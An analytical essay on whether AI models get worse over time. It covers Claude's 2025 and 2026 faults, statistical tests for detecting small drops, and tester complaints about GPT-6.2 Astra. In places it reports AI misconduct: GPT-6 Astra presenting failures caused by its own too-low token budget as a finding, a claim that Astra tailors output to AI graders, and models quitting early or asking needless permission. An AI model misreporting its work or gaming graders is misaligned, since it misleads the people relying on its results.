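| GPT-4's task | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
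| Say whether a number is prime (1,000 questions) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count the "happy numbers" in a range (500 questions) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Write code that passes its tests exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

On the code test, the June version wrapped its programs in the formatting marks that a chat window uses to display code, but the automatic checker accepted only bare code. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June programs passed more often than the March ones. The June version ignored an instruction, since the prompt had asked for code and nothing else, but someone copying code from the chat window would have been better off with the June version.

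In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. In the version of the paper they read, every number in the prime test was prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

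The prime figures in the table come from the later version of the paper, which adds 500 composite numbers, but adding them doesn't fully answer the objection. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range the researchers used end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who checked only the last digit, calling those numbers composite and the rest prime, would score about 84 percent, the same as the March version. Someone who called every number composite would score 50 percent, about the same as the June version.

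The fall in accuracy on happy numbers is harder to dismiss. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) Without an instruction to work step by step, the March version got 27 percent right and the June version 32 percent. With the instruction, the March version wrote about 2,160 characters and got 84 percent right, while the June version wrote ten characters and got 35 percent right. The June version seems to have stopped following the instruction that had made the March version much more accurate.

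Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can hurt users as much as a real loss of ability, because users' old prompts may stop working. OpenAI also conceded in July 2023 that performance might get worse on some tasks even though most of its metrics had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Other complaints had no known change behind them. In August 2024, when Arena's voters were judging unchanged models more harshly, Anthropic responded to complaints by saying it had changed neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor the system that ran it (quoted in Willison, 2024). A company that regularly hears such complaints can easily start to discount them.

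### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August there were enough reports to prompt an investigation, which found three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic described the faults on 17 September in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

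| Fault | Dates | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers configured for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in) |
| Server settings | 25 to 28 August, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | The software sometimes chose very unlikely tokens |
| Compiler | Almost two weeks from late August | Mainly Haiku 3.5 | The software sometimes overlooked the most likely token |

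According to the notes on McAllister's report for Anthropic, the wrong server settings had the most visible effects, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code.

The routing fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. That share began to rise on 29 August and peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic estimated that about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to a particular type of server, later ones tended to go to the same type.

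Sticky routing makes the average share of misrouted requests misleading. Suppose 10,000 users each send 100 requests, and 0.8 percent of all requests go to the wrong server. If the software picked those requests at random, about 55 percent of users would get at least one bad answer, and hardly anyone would get more than a few. If it instead sent all of an affected user's requests to the wrong server, 80 users would get only bad answers and the other 9,920 would notice nothing. The 80 would insist that Claude had become much worse and the rest would tell them they were imagining it, though both groups would be describing their own experience accurately.

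Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the problem, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", as the company wrote in a passage that Willison quoted. A coding agent that writes a broken line will often see the error message and fix the line. It still passes the test, but a user would wait longer and use more of their allowance. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had sent them in as feedback.

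The share of affected requests was also too small for most tests to detect. If a model normally passes 80 percent of single-request tasks, and every request sent to the wrong server fails, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests lowers the score by less than two-thirds of a point. If 16 percent are misrouted but 60 percent of those still succeed, the score falls by about three points, and only during the worst hour.

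Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them in more places. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn suggests that Anthropic relied on the wrong tool, since it apparently had no unit tests (small automatic checks of one piece of code) for the compiler fault. He has a point, because a check that the software keeps the most likely token can fail on a single example, whereas a benchmark might need thousands of tasks to show the effect.

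Users were right about the timing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025), complaints accumulated mainly from late August, and one Reddit user called Claude "significantly dumber" and said it had ignored its own plan. Some users also suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening its models when demand was high. The company denied ever doing so, and nothing it found supports that suspicion.

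### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next complaints were about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which lets the model read files, run commands and edit code on a user's computer. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes that also affected two related products. Customers who used the models directly through the API did not have these problems.

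Anthropic made one of the changes deliberately. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits. A message in the program told users about the change, and they could switch back, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. Its tests had detected this drop in quality, but the company had misjudged how much customers would mind.

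The second problem was a bug that lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Claude Code keeps a record of Claude's reasoning during a task and sends it back to the model at every turn, so that the model has the reasons for its earlier edits. To save time and money when users returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, Claude Code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost the reasoning behind that step too.

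The model kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do. Users said it was forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. The bug also made Claude Code reprocess text it had already sent, instead of reusing it at a much lower cost. Anthropic believes this is why some people reported using up their limits too fast, which had looked like a separate complaint about pricing.

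On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the new line. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

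Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, how many tasks were in the one that showed a drop, or whether "3 percent" means percentage points. If it ran twenty unrelated evaluations, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent. But the same evaluation showed a drop for two models, which makes a false alarm less likely.

### The evidence users gathered

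The most detailed evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. In early April she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. According to Claw Times, Claude's average number of code reads before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo also used a script to detect when Claude stopped too early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. It found no such cases before 8 March, then about ten a day until the end of the month.

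These measures can reveal a change much sooner than a pass rate can. Even if the number of reads before an edit had a standard deviation of 5, a fall of 4.6 would be more than six standard errors with 100 edits before and 100 after. But fewer reads don't necessarily mean worse code, since a better model might need to read less. The data also came from a single team, with no comparison group to rule out a change in the team's work. The jump from zero is persuasive only if the script was already running in the same form before 8 March.

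Laurenzo dated the change accurately. Anthropic says it lowered the default effort on 4 March, four days before her script began to record problems. She was also right to suspect that Claude was reasoning less, but her proposed cause was probably wrong. According to Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget*, she had linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning, at first in 1.5 percent of reasoning blocks and about a week later in all of them.

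Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this change affected only what users saw. Saved sessions no longer contained the reasoning, so anyone analysing them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a setting from 9 February that let Opus 4.6 adjust how long it reasoned. Anthropic's later report does not list that setting as a fault, and we don't know how much it contributed to what Laurenzo saw.

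Her data could have captured only the first few days of the reasoning bug, and the length limit came after she had published. Other people's complaints fit the bug better. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who set Claude's effort to maximum and still found that it ignored instructions and repeated its mistakes. He wasn't using the lower default effort, so it can't explain these problems, but the loss of reasoning could.

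Some of the other published figures were less useful. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. These are nearly identical scores for three different models, so the tests don't show whether Claude Code declined in March. Nolan also reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47 percent drop in code quality, but gives no sample size and doesn't explain how the company combined defects, security problems and completed tasks into one figure.

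Complaints also continued after Anthropic made its last fix on 20 April. One user Nolan quotes said after Anthropic's announcement that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days. There may have been another fault, or people who have lost trust in a tool may blame it for every bad result. User reports seem to be better evidence of when a problem starts than of when it ends.

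Anthropic was slow to accept users' complaints. Nolan writes that the company first implied nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. As late as 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned the theory that people had got used to the model and begun to notice its flaws. That theory is reasonable in general, but it doesn't explain why people's usage limits ran out faster.

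Many users thought Anthropic was cutting quality because it was short of computing power. The company said it never intentionally degrades its models and denied that computing shortages were behind the lower default effort, though it acknowledged that its infrastructure was stretched. The suspicion was plausible because lower effort and shorter answers both save computing power, but the reasoning bug made Claude Code more expensive to run. Outsiders can't tell how much cost influenced the original decisions.

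### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day, but many were using a different build from the one customers had. An internal experiment with message queues made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find the cause.

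The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. Benchmark tasks normally start in a fresh session and run without a break, so running more of them would not have exposed the bug. Programmers could trigger it every day by returning to the same session after a long lunch.

A larger benchmark would therefore not have helped catch the reasoning bug. Anthropic would have needed to test sessions that were left idle and then resumed, perhaps by setting the clock forward. The initial set of evaluations for the length limit was too narrow and may also have been too small.

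Published benchmark scores didn't help customers either. A developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) complained that it "feels deceptive" to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark scores measured with an older one.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and introduce risky changes gradually. Gradual introduction is probably the most useful, because customers use the product in ways that test designers forget to cover. But it works only if the company compares customers with and without the change, using a measure more informative than thumbs-up ratings.

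### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

Suppose a harness change lowers Claude's pass rate from 80 to 77 percent. We want a test that would catch this four times out of five (80 percent power), and that gives a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. If the old and new versions each do their own random set of tasks, the number needed per version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

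The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Because the size of the drop is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

Giving both versions the same tasks makes the test much more efficient, because some tasks are easy for both and others are too hard for both. Only the tasks on which the versions differ tell us which is better. If they differ on a tenth of the tasks, the number falls to

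(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapt a 1947 test by the statistician Quinn McNemar for this purpose. Imagine 1,000 tasks with these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 735 | 65 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 165 |

The old version passed 800 tasks and the new one 770. They agreed on 900 tasks, so the test uses only the other 100, of which the old version alone passed 65. If the new version were just as good, each of those 100 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the chance of getting at least 65 heads in 100 tosses, about 0.2 percent, which is strong evidence of a decline. If we treated the two scores as separate samples, the *p*-value would be about 5 percent, and a company could easily dismiss the same result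 as noise.

This version of the test is one-sided, meaning it looks only for a decline, which would reduce the 870 tasks above to about 690.

Kübler and colleagues tested their method on language models modified to be cheaper to run, for example by storing some numbers less precisely, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions. Rerunning the same Llama model changed whether 1.3 percent of its answers counted as correct, and using different hardware or software changed this for up to 2.8 percent. These changes cancelled out, and the test correctly found no decline.

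Counting changed answers is not enough to detect a decline. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B changed 8.7 and 9.0 percent of answers, but only the second got significantly worse, by 0.79 points.

The researchers also say they can detect a drop of 0.3 points, but that result is weaker than it sounds. They combined the benchmarks in three ways and counted a decline if any of the three gave a *p*-value below 5 percent. Having three chances makes a false alarm more likely, and none of the values they got (2.5, 4.6 and 7.6 percent) would pass a standard correction for that.

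One of their suggestions, removing questions that give the same result on every run, could save a lot of money. When they ran one model ten times with a little randomness, almost half of the questions in a large benchmark fit that description. Removing them kept more than 85 percent of the changed answers in later comparisons.

Coding agents are harder to test than models that answer a short question. An agent makes many choices during a task, so the same version may pass it today and fail it tomorrow. This increases the share of tasks that one version passes and another fails. If two versions had pass rates of 80 and 77 percent and their results on each task were unrelated, they would differ on 34 percent of tasks, and testing them on the same tasks would be no better than testing them on different ones.

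### What independent trackers can detect

Outsiders have begun to test Claude Code every day. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one such project, started in response to Anthropic's 2025 faults. The project runs the latest public version of Claude Code on a selection of real programming problems, so it tests the same build that customers use.

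The tracker's weakness is its small sample. In early 2026 it ran about 50 tasks a day, which its developer estimated would have cost $100 to $150 if he had paid by usage. He acknowledged that the daily results were too uncertain to be very useful and that weekly ones were better. A co-creator of SWE-bench, an older benchmark of the same kind, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

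We can estimate roughly what 50 tasks a day would have found in 2026, assuming a normal pass rate of 80 percent and an equally long period for comparison before each change:

| Change | Would ordinary test runs trigger it? | Runs while it lasted | Smallest drop it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Yes, at the default setting | 1,700 | 4 points |
| Lost reasoning | Only after an hour's break in a session | 750 | None, without such breaks |
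| Length limit | Yes | 200 | 12 points |

The tracker might have caught the lower default if the effect was fairly large, but it had almost no chance of catching a 3 percent drop that lasted four days. Detecting a drop that small would take 2,900 tasks per version. At $2 to $3 per task, that would cost roughly $6,000 to $9,000, which is a lot for a volunteer but very little for Anthropic.

A tracker uses the service as a single customer, so it could have misjudged the routing fault of 2025. Sticky routing could have sent all its requests to healthy servers, or many of them to faulty ones. The tracker might have reported no problem while thousands of people were getting bad answers, or a collapse that most people never experienced. Several accounts in different places would give more representative results.

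Daily testing also produces false alarms. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a chart of daily pass rates with 90 percent confidence intervals. Even if neither tool had changed, we would expect each tool's interval to miss its true rate on nine or ten of the 95 days. A user who already believes that Claude got worse on a particular day therefore has a decent chance of finding a chart that seems to confirm it.

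When quality really drops, a tracker that always updates to the latest release of Claude Code can't show whether the model, the servers or the harness caused it. Running an older release alongside the current one would help, as would testing the same model through the developer interface. In April 2026, scores through the developer interface should have held steady while Claude Code's fell, which would have pointed to the harness.

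If companies announced every change to a system prompt or default setting, a tracker could compare the weeks before and after a known date instead of searching months of data for a drop that might be chance. Users would benefit too. One programmer who replied to Cherny said he had lost perhaps a day of work before learning that the default effort had changed, and that he had no terrible sessions after setting it to maximum.

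## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: high scores and unhappy testers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Both had some of the best benchmark scores of any model at the time but drew complaints. About a week after GPT-6 Astra came out, users said it had got worse since its release. In November, several people who had tried GPT-6.2 Astra before its release advised others against it. There is almost no evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra declined, but several measurements are relevant to the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra.

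### GPT-6 Astra after its first week

The early reviews were mostly good. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, ran more than 20 billion tokens through GPT-6 Astra before the launch and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer. *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* was more reserved. Its reviewers kept some of Astra's writing, consulting work and designs, but found that Claude Fable 5.1 did better on complicated apps and that Astra tended to add unnecessary text and interface elements. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a computer-use test and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

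Nobody appears to have run the same tasks on GPT-6 Astra at the same settings before and after users began to complain, so we can't tell whether it got worse. Comparing the published index scores is no substitute for such a test and could easily mislead.

| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older version, still widely quoted after the launch | 61 | 66 |
| Version current by 9 September | 53 | 53 |

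These figures come from Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, which points out that most comparisons at the time used the outdated version. The change of tests lowered Astra's score from 61 to 53 and Fable's by 13 points, so a reader who saw both Astra scores in different articles could wrongly conclude that the model had got worse in its first week. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the next version, which followed in late October.

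By contrast, Fable 5.1's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 164 in September, according to Lee, to 166 on 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra was still ahead. Epoch had presumably recalculated the index as new results came in. Neither company designed its index to show whether a model had changed since its release.

Luck could give some users the impression that a model has declined within a week, whereas rising standards probably take longer to have that effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and each user gives it ten tasks in the first week. About 15 percent of users will see nine or ten successes, with an average of 9.2. In the second week, the same users will average seven, although the model hasn't changed. Another 15 percent will start with five successes or fewer and see an improvement, but they have no reason to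 post a complaint. With a large number of users, luck alone could produce thousands of sincere reports that the model had got worse.

Usage limits are another possible explanation. Le Recul found that a $20-a-month subscription wasn't enough for normal use of either Astra or Fable 5.1, so some people may have reached the limits only after the first few days. A real fault is also possible, as the Claude cases show, and an independent test as small as the Claude Code tracker could have missed it. OpenAI's own records would provide much better data.

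### What the testers of GPT-6.2 Astra reported

OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as its most capable model for complex professional work, at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that people with early access repeatedly complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments too soon, and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand.

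The most detailed account is from Theo Browne, a programmer who reviews AI tools. He tests new models on a project to rewrite the programming language TypeScript in Rust, another language. *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that he had already spent more than $300,000 on tokens for this project, and that seven days of work with GPT-6.2 Astra made no progress. Keverenge reports that one project performed worse after days of attempted improvements. Browne called the release OpenAI's worst ever.

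Browne also listed many strengths. He thought GPT-6.2 Astra was an excellent reviewer that found problems other models missed, and that it sometimes came up with very good new solutions. He rated it world-class at 3D work and games and extremely strong at operating a computer, and he said the quality of its code had improved a lot. His complaint was that the model could do many difficult things well and still fail to move a large project forward.

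Matt Shumer, the former chief executive of the AI writing company HyperWrite, was harsher than Browne but gave much less detail. He said the model was practically unusable and that he didn't want to waste words on a review. He didn't describe what he tried, so nobody can check whether he found the same faults.

凤凰网, citing unnamed sources, also reports that OpenAI's engineers had stopped using GPT-6.2 Astra for daily work and switched to a very fast version of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. If true, this would be weak evidence against Astra, since programmers might choose a faster model for routine work even if they thought the slower one was better.

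Two named critics are a very small sample, and OpenAI hasn't said how many people had early access. Both critics knew which model they were using, and their work is far from typical, since few customers will ask a model to rewrite a programming language. But reviewers who depend on a company for early access have some reason to be kind, so I would give their criticism more weight than the same number of angry posts by strangers.

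### Did the testers have an older version?

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before the launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. This objection is reasonable, because a reviewer who spent seven days on one project and published on launch day must have started before those changes.

But Sottiaux acknowledged that OpenAI still had work to do on creative taste and ease of use, according to Keverenge. Altman also wrote in his launch announcement that the company had more to do on "making the models nice to work with" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

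Mowshowitz, whose long reviews of new models collect many people's reactions, published his review of GPT-6.2 Astra on 27 November, when the public had been using the final version for ten days. He found that some people liked it but most did not, so the last-minute changes evidently hadn't won over the people whose reactions he follows. He thinks the model can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted and tends to do more than the task requires.

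His collection is broader than the launch-day reviews, but it still can't tell us what share of ordinary customers were unhappy.

### What the benchmarks show

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' index, five points above GPT-6 Astra in late October. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its maximum setting, but Mowshowitz notes that it drops to 62 at the next setting down, level with Astra. The maximum setting is also too slow and expensive to reflect what most people experience. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, with more than four minutes before the first word of an answer.

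The two models also roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. On GDPx, the set of 206 professional tasks, Astra is clearly ahead of Fable 5.2. It also did very well on several narrower tests. Its score on a robotics benchmark was 41 percent, compared with a previous best of 20 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the player has to work out without instructions, it was the first model to score 100 percent. (GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9 percent, so this test had almost no room left to show an improvement.)

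Software engineering, one of the eleven fields on GDPx, is the exception. Kan and colleagues describe Astra as bad in it. GPT-6 Astra had already shown a milder form of this weakness on Epoch's index in September. Browne and Shumer both work in software, so their impressions conflict less with the benchmarks than the overall rankings suggest.

A large gain in one field can hide a weakness in another. On the GDPx tasks about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, Astra scored 37.6 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3 percent. If the eleven fields count equally, that gap alone gives Astra an overall lead of 2.6 points, though a programmer might not benefit from it at all.

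The alignment result might be related to one of the complaints. SemiAnalysis, the research company that publishes GDPx, said that much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. An insurer would want that, but for a programmer who leaves a model to work overnight, finding in the morning that it stopped to ask permission feels much like finding that it gave up. To tell whether this explains any of the testers' reports, someone would have to check their logs for whether the model had asked a question or declared the job finished.

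Arena's votes are largely inconclusive. In September, Improvado, a marketing analytics company, reported that Fable 5.1 was first on Arena's agent leaderboard but that its error bars overlapped with GPT-6 Astra's. Claude models held the top two places in late November, so GPT-6.2 Astra was third at best, if it had enough sessions to be listed.

Mowshowitz says that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user meant. If he is right, benchmarks that use a model to mark answers would overrate Astra, while tests with an answer key or a human judge would not. One way to check is to have people grade the same work.

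### Epoch AI's test of models on its own work

Epoch AI has done something close to this with tasks from its own office. The project began in February 2026, when Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job. The models failed every task he gave them.

In a larger round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its regular work, from designing graphics to planning research projects and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch scored each result against a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 percent means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

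GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were in the next round, which Epoch published on 17 November. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, according to Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The average scores for the two companies' best models were:

| Round | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% |
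| November | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |

If Epoch kept the tasks and the standard the same, GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than its predecessor at this work, despite scoring five points higher on Artificial Analysis' index. Fable improved by 17 points between the same two rounds. In both rounds, Fable also did better than Epoch's own index would suggest. It was level with Astra on the work in October despite trailing on the index, and well ahead in November, when the two were level on the index.

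If a task has 20 equally weighted requirements, a score of 65 percent leaves seven for a person to fix, while 82 percent leaves three or four. Someone who had to check and repair both models' work could well find one about twice as annoying as the other, even though their benchmark scores are nearly identical.

Even Fable's work would need revising. Hong and colleagues stress that a 65 percent score is a failed task, because Epoch would reject the work or send it back if an employee submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

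### What hand grading catches

One of the October failures shows why a person needs to look at the whole piece of work. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

The experiment might have scored quite well on a benchmark, because the code ran, the analysis followed from the data, and the write-up had a clear conclusion. But a fifth of the runs were empty, and a researcher would notice that and ask why. An answer key couldn't have revealed the mistake, since nobody knows the result of a new experiment in advance.

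Fable 5.1 failed in a different way when Epoch asked it for a chart and gave it many examples of Epoch's style. The model crammed in so much information that the chart communicated nothing well, while Epoch's designer produced a simple, clean one. Both charts could have passed an automated check for correct numbers and labeled axes.

The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. AI graders may share this preference, so benchmarks that use them could miss the faults that would most irritate a human reader.

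Epoch's graders use a rubric to judge whether the work is good enough, much as Arena voters can reject both answers by clicking "both are bad". But Epoch's graders know the job and look at the finished product, while Arena voters usually judge a single exchange.

### How far to trust the 17-point gap

Epoch's test has serious limits, starting with the small number of tasks. Assume that the November round also had 11 tasks and that each counted equally. If the difference between the two models' scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gap would be

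20 / √11 ≈ 6 points

and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would run from −3 to 37, so chance could explain the whole gap. Two disasters would also be enough. If Astra had scored zero on two tasks where Fable scored 90 percent, and the models had tied on the other nine, the average gap would be 16 points.

The rubric also reflects what one employer wants: Epoch is a research group with its own house style. A law firm or a games studio might grade the same models differently. Astra leads on GDPx, which covers many more fields. Epoch's result is therefore a better guide for people who write research reports than for people who design chips.

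Epoch's staff wrote the standard, supplied the human examples and judged the results. If graders knew which model had done the work, its reputation could have influenced them, especially on questions of taste such as whether a chart is too crowded. Hiding the models' names would help, though a grader who has read a lot of output from both might still recognise the style.

No model met the standard on any task, also partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Before the October report, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Dropping tasks once a model can do them leaves mostly tasks that models can't do. In the November round, two Claude models did reach a lower standard on one task, analyzing a data center, where their work was at the level Epoch would expect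 of a contractor.

Epoch published its results on the day GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so it must have had early access and may have tested a version without some of the final changes. Sottiaux raised the same objection about the reviewers. Repeating the tasks on the released model would show how much the final changes helped.

### Which complaints hold up

The measurements most strongly support the complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra was disappointing on large software projects. GDPx found a weakness in software engineering without relying on users' impressions of the model. Browne's praise for its code doesn't contradict this, because a model can write good individual functions and still make bad decisions about a whole project. The GDPx evidence is thin, however. If its 206 tasks are spread evenly, only about 19 concern software engineering.

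Epoch's results fit the broader complaint that a smarter model had not become a better colleague. They also partly support the complaint about confusing summaries, since the models it tested struggled to identify the findings that mattered. But Epoch reported this about the models in general, so its results don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra's summaries were worse than Fable's or GPT-6 Astra's.

Shumer's claim that the model was practically unusable is inaccurate as a general verdict. A model that meets 65 percent of a demanding employer's requirements can do useful work, and Browne himself praised its reviewing, 3D work and computer use. The benchmark results also contradict any suggestion that GPT-6.2 Astra was less capable overall than the model it replaced.

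The evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra gets stuck in loops is mixed. It used 64 percent fewer actions than the human baseline on 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and it cost far less per benchmark task than its predecessor. Constant looping would have raised both the number of actions and the cost. But a game gives continuous feedback and has a definite end. In a project that lasts for days, the model has to judge its own progress, and it may get stuck when it does so.

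Low cost is weaker evidence that the model doesn't stop early, because a model that gives up also uses fewer tokens. But its scores rose, which suggests that it didn't give up often on benchmark tasks. It may still do so on long, open-ended projects, for which we have only the testers' accounts.

A direct test would give GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra the same multi-day projects and record how often each repeated a failed approach or stopped with work left to do. Someone who hadn't followed the project would then read the model's final summary and say which parts of the work the model had finished. If the older model abandoned 10 percent of projects and the newer one 25 percent, a study would need about 100 projects per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than any reviewer can manage, but OpenAI could run the study, or look for the same pattern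 in the sessions of customers who have agreed to share their data.
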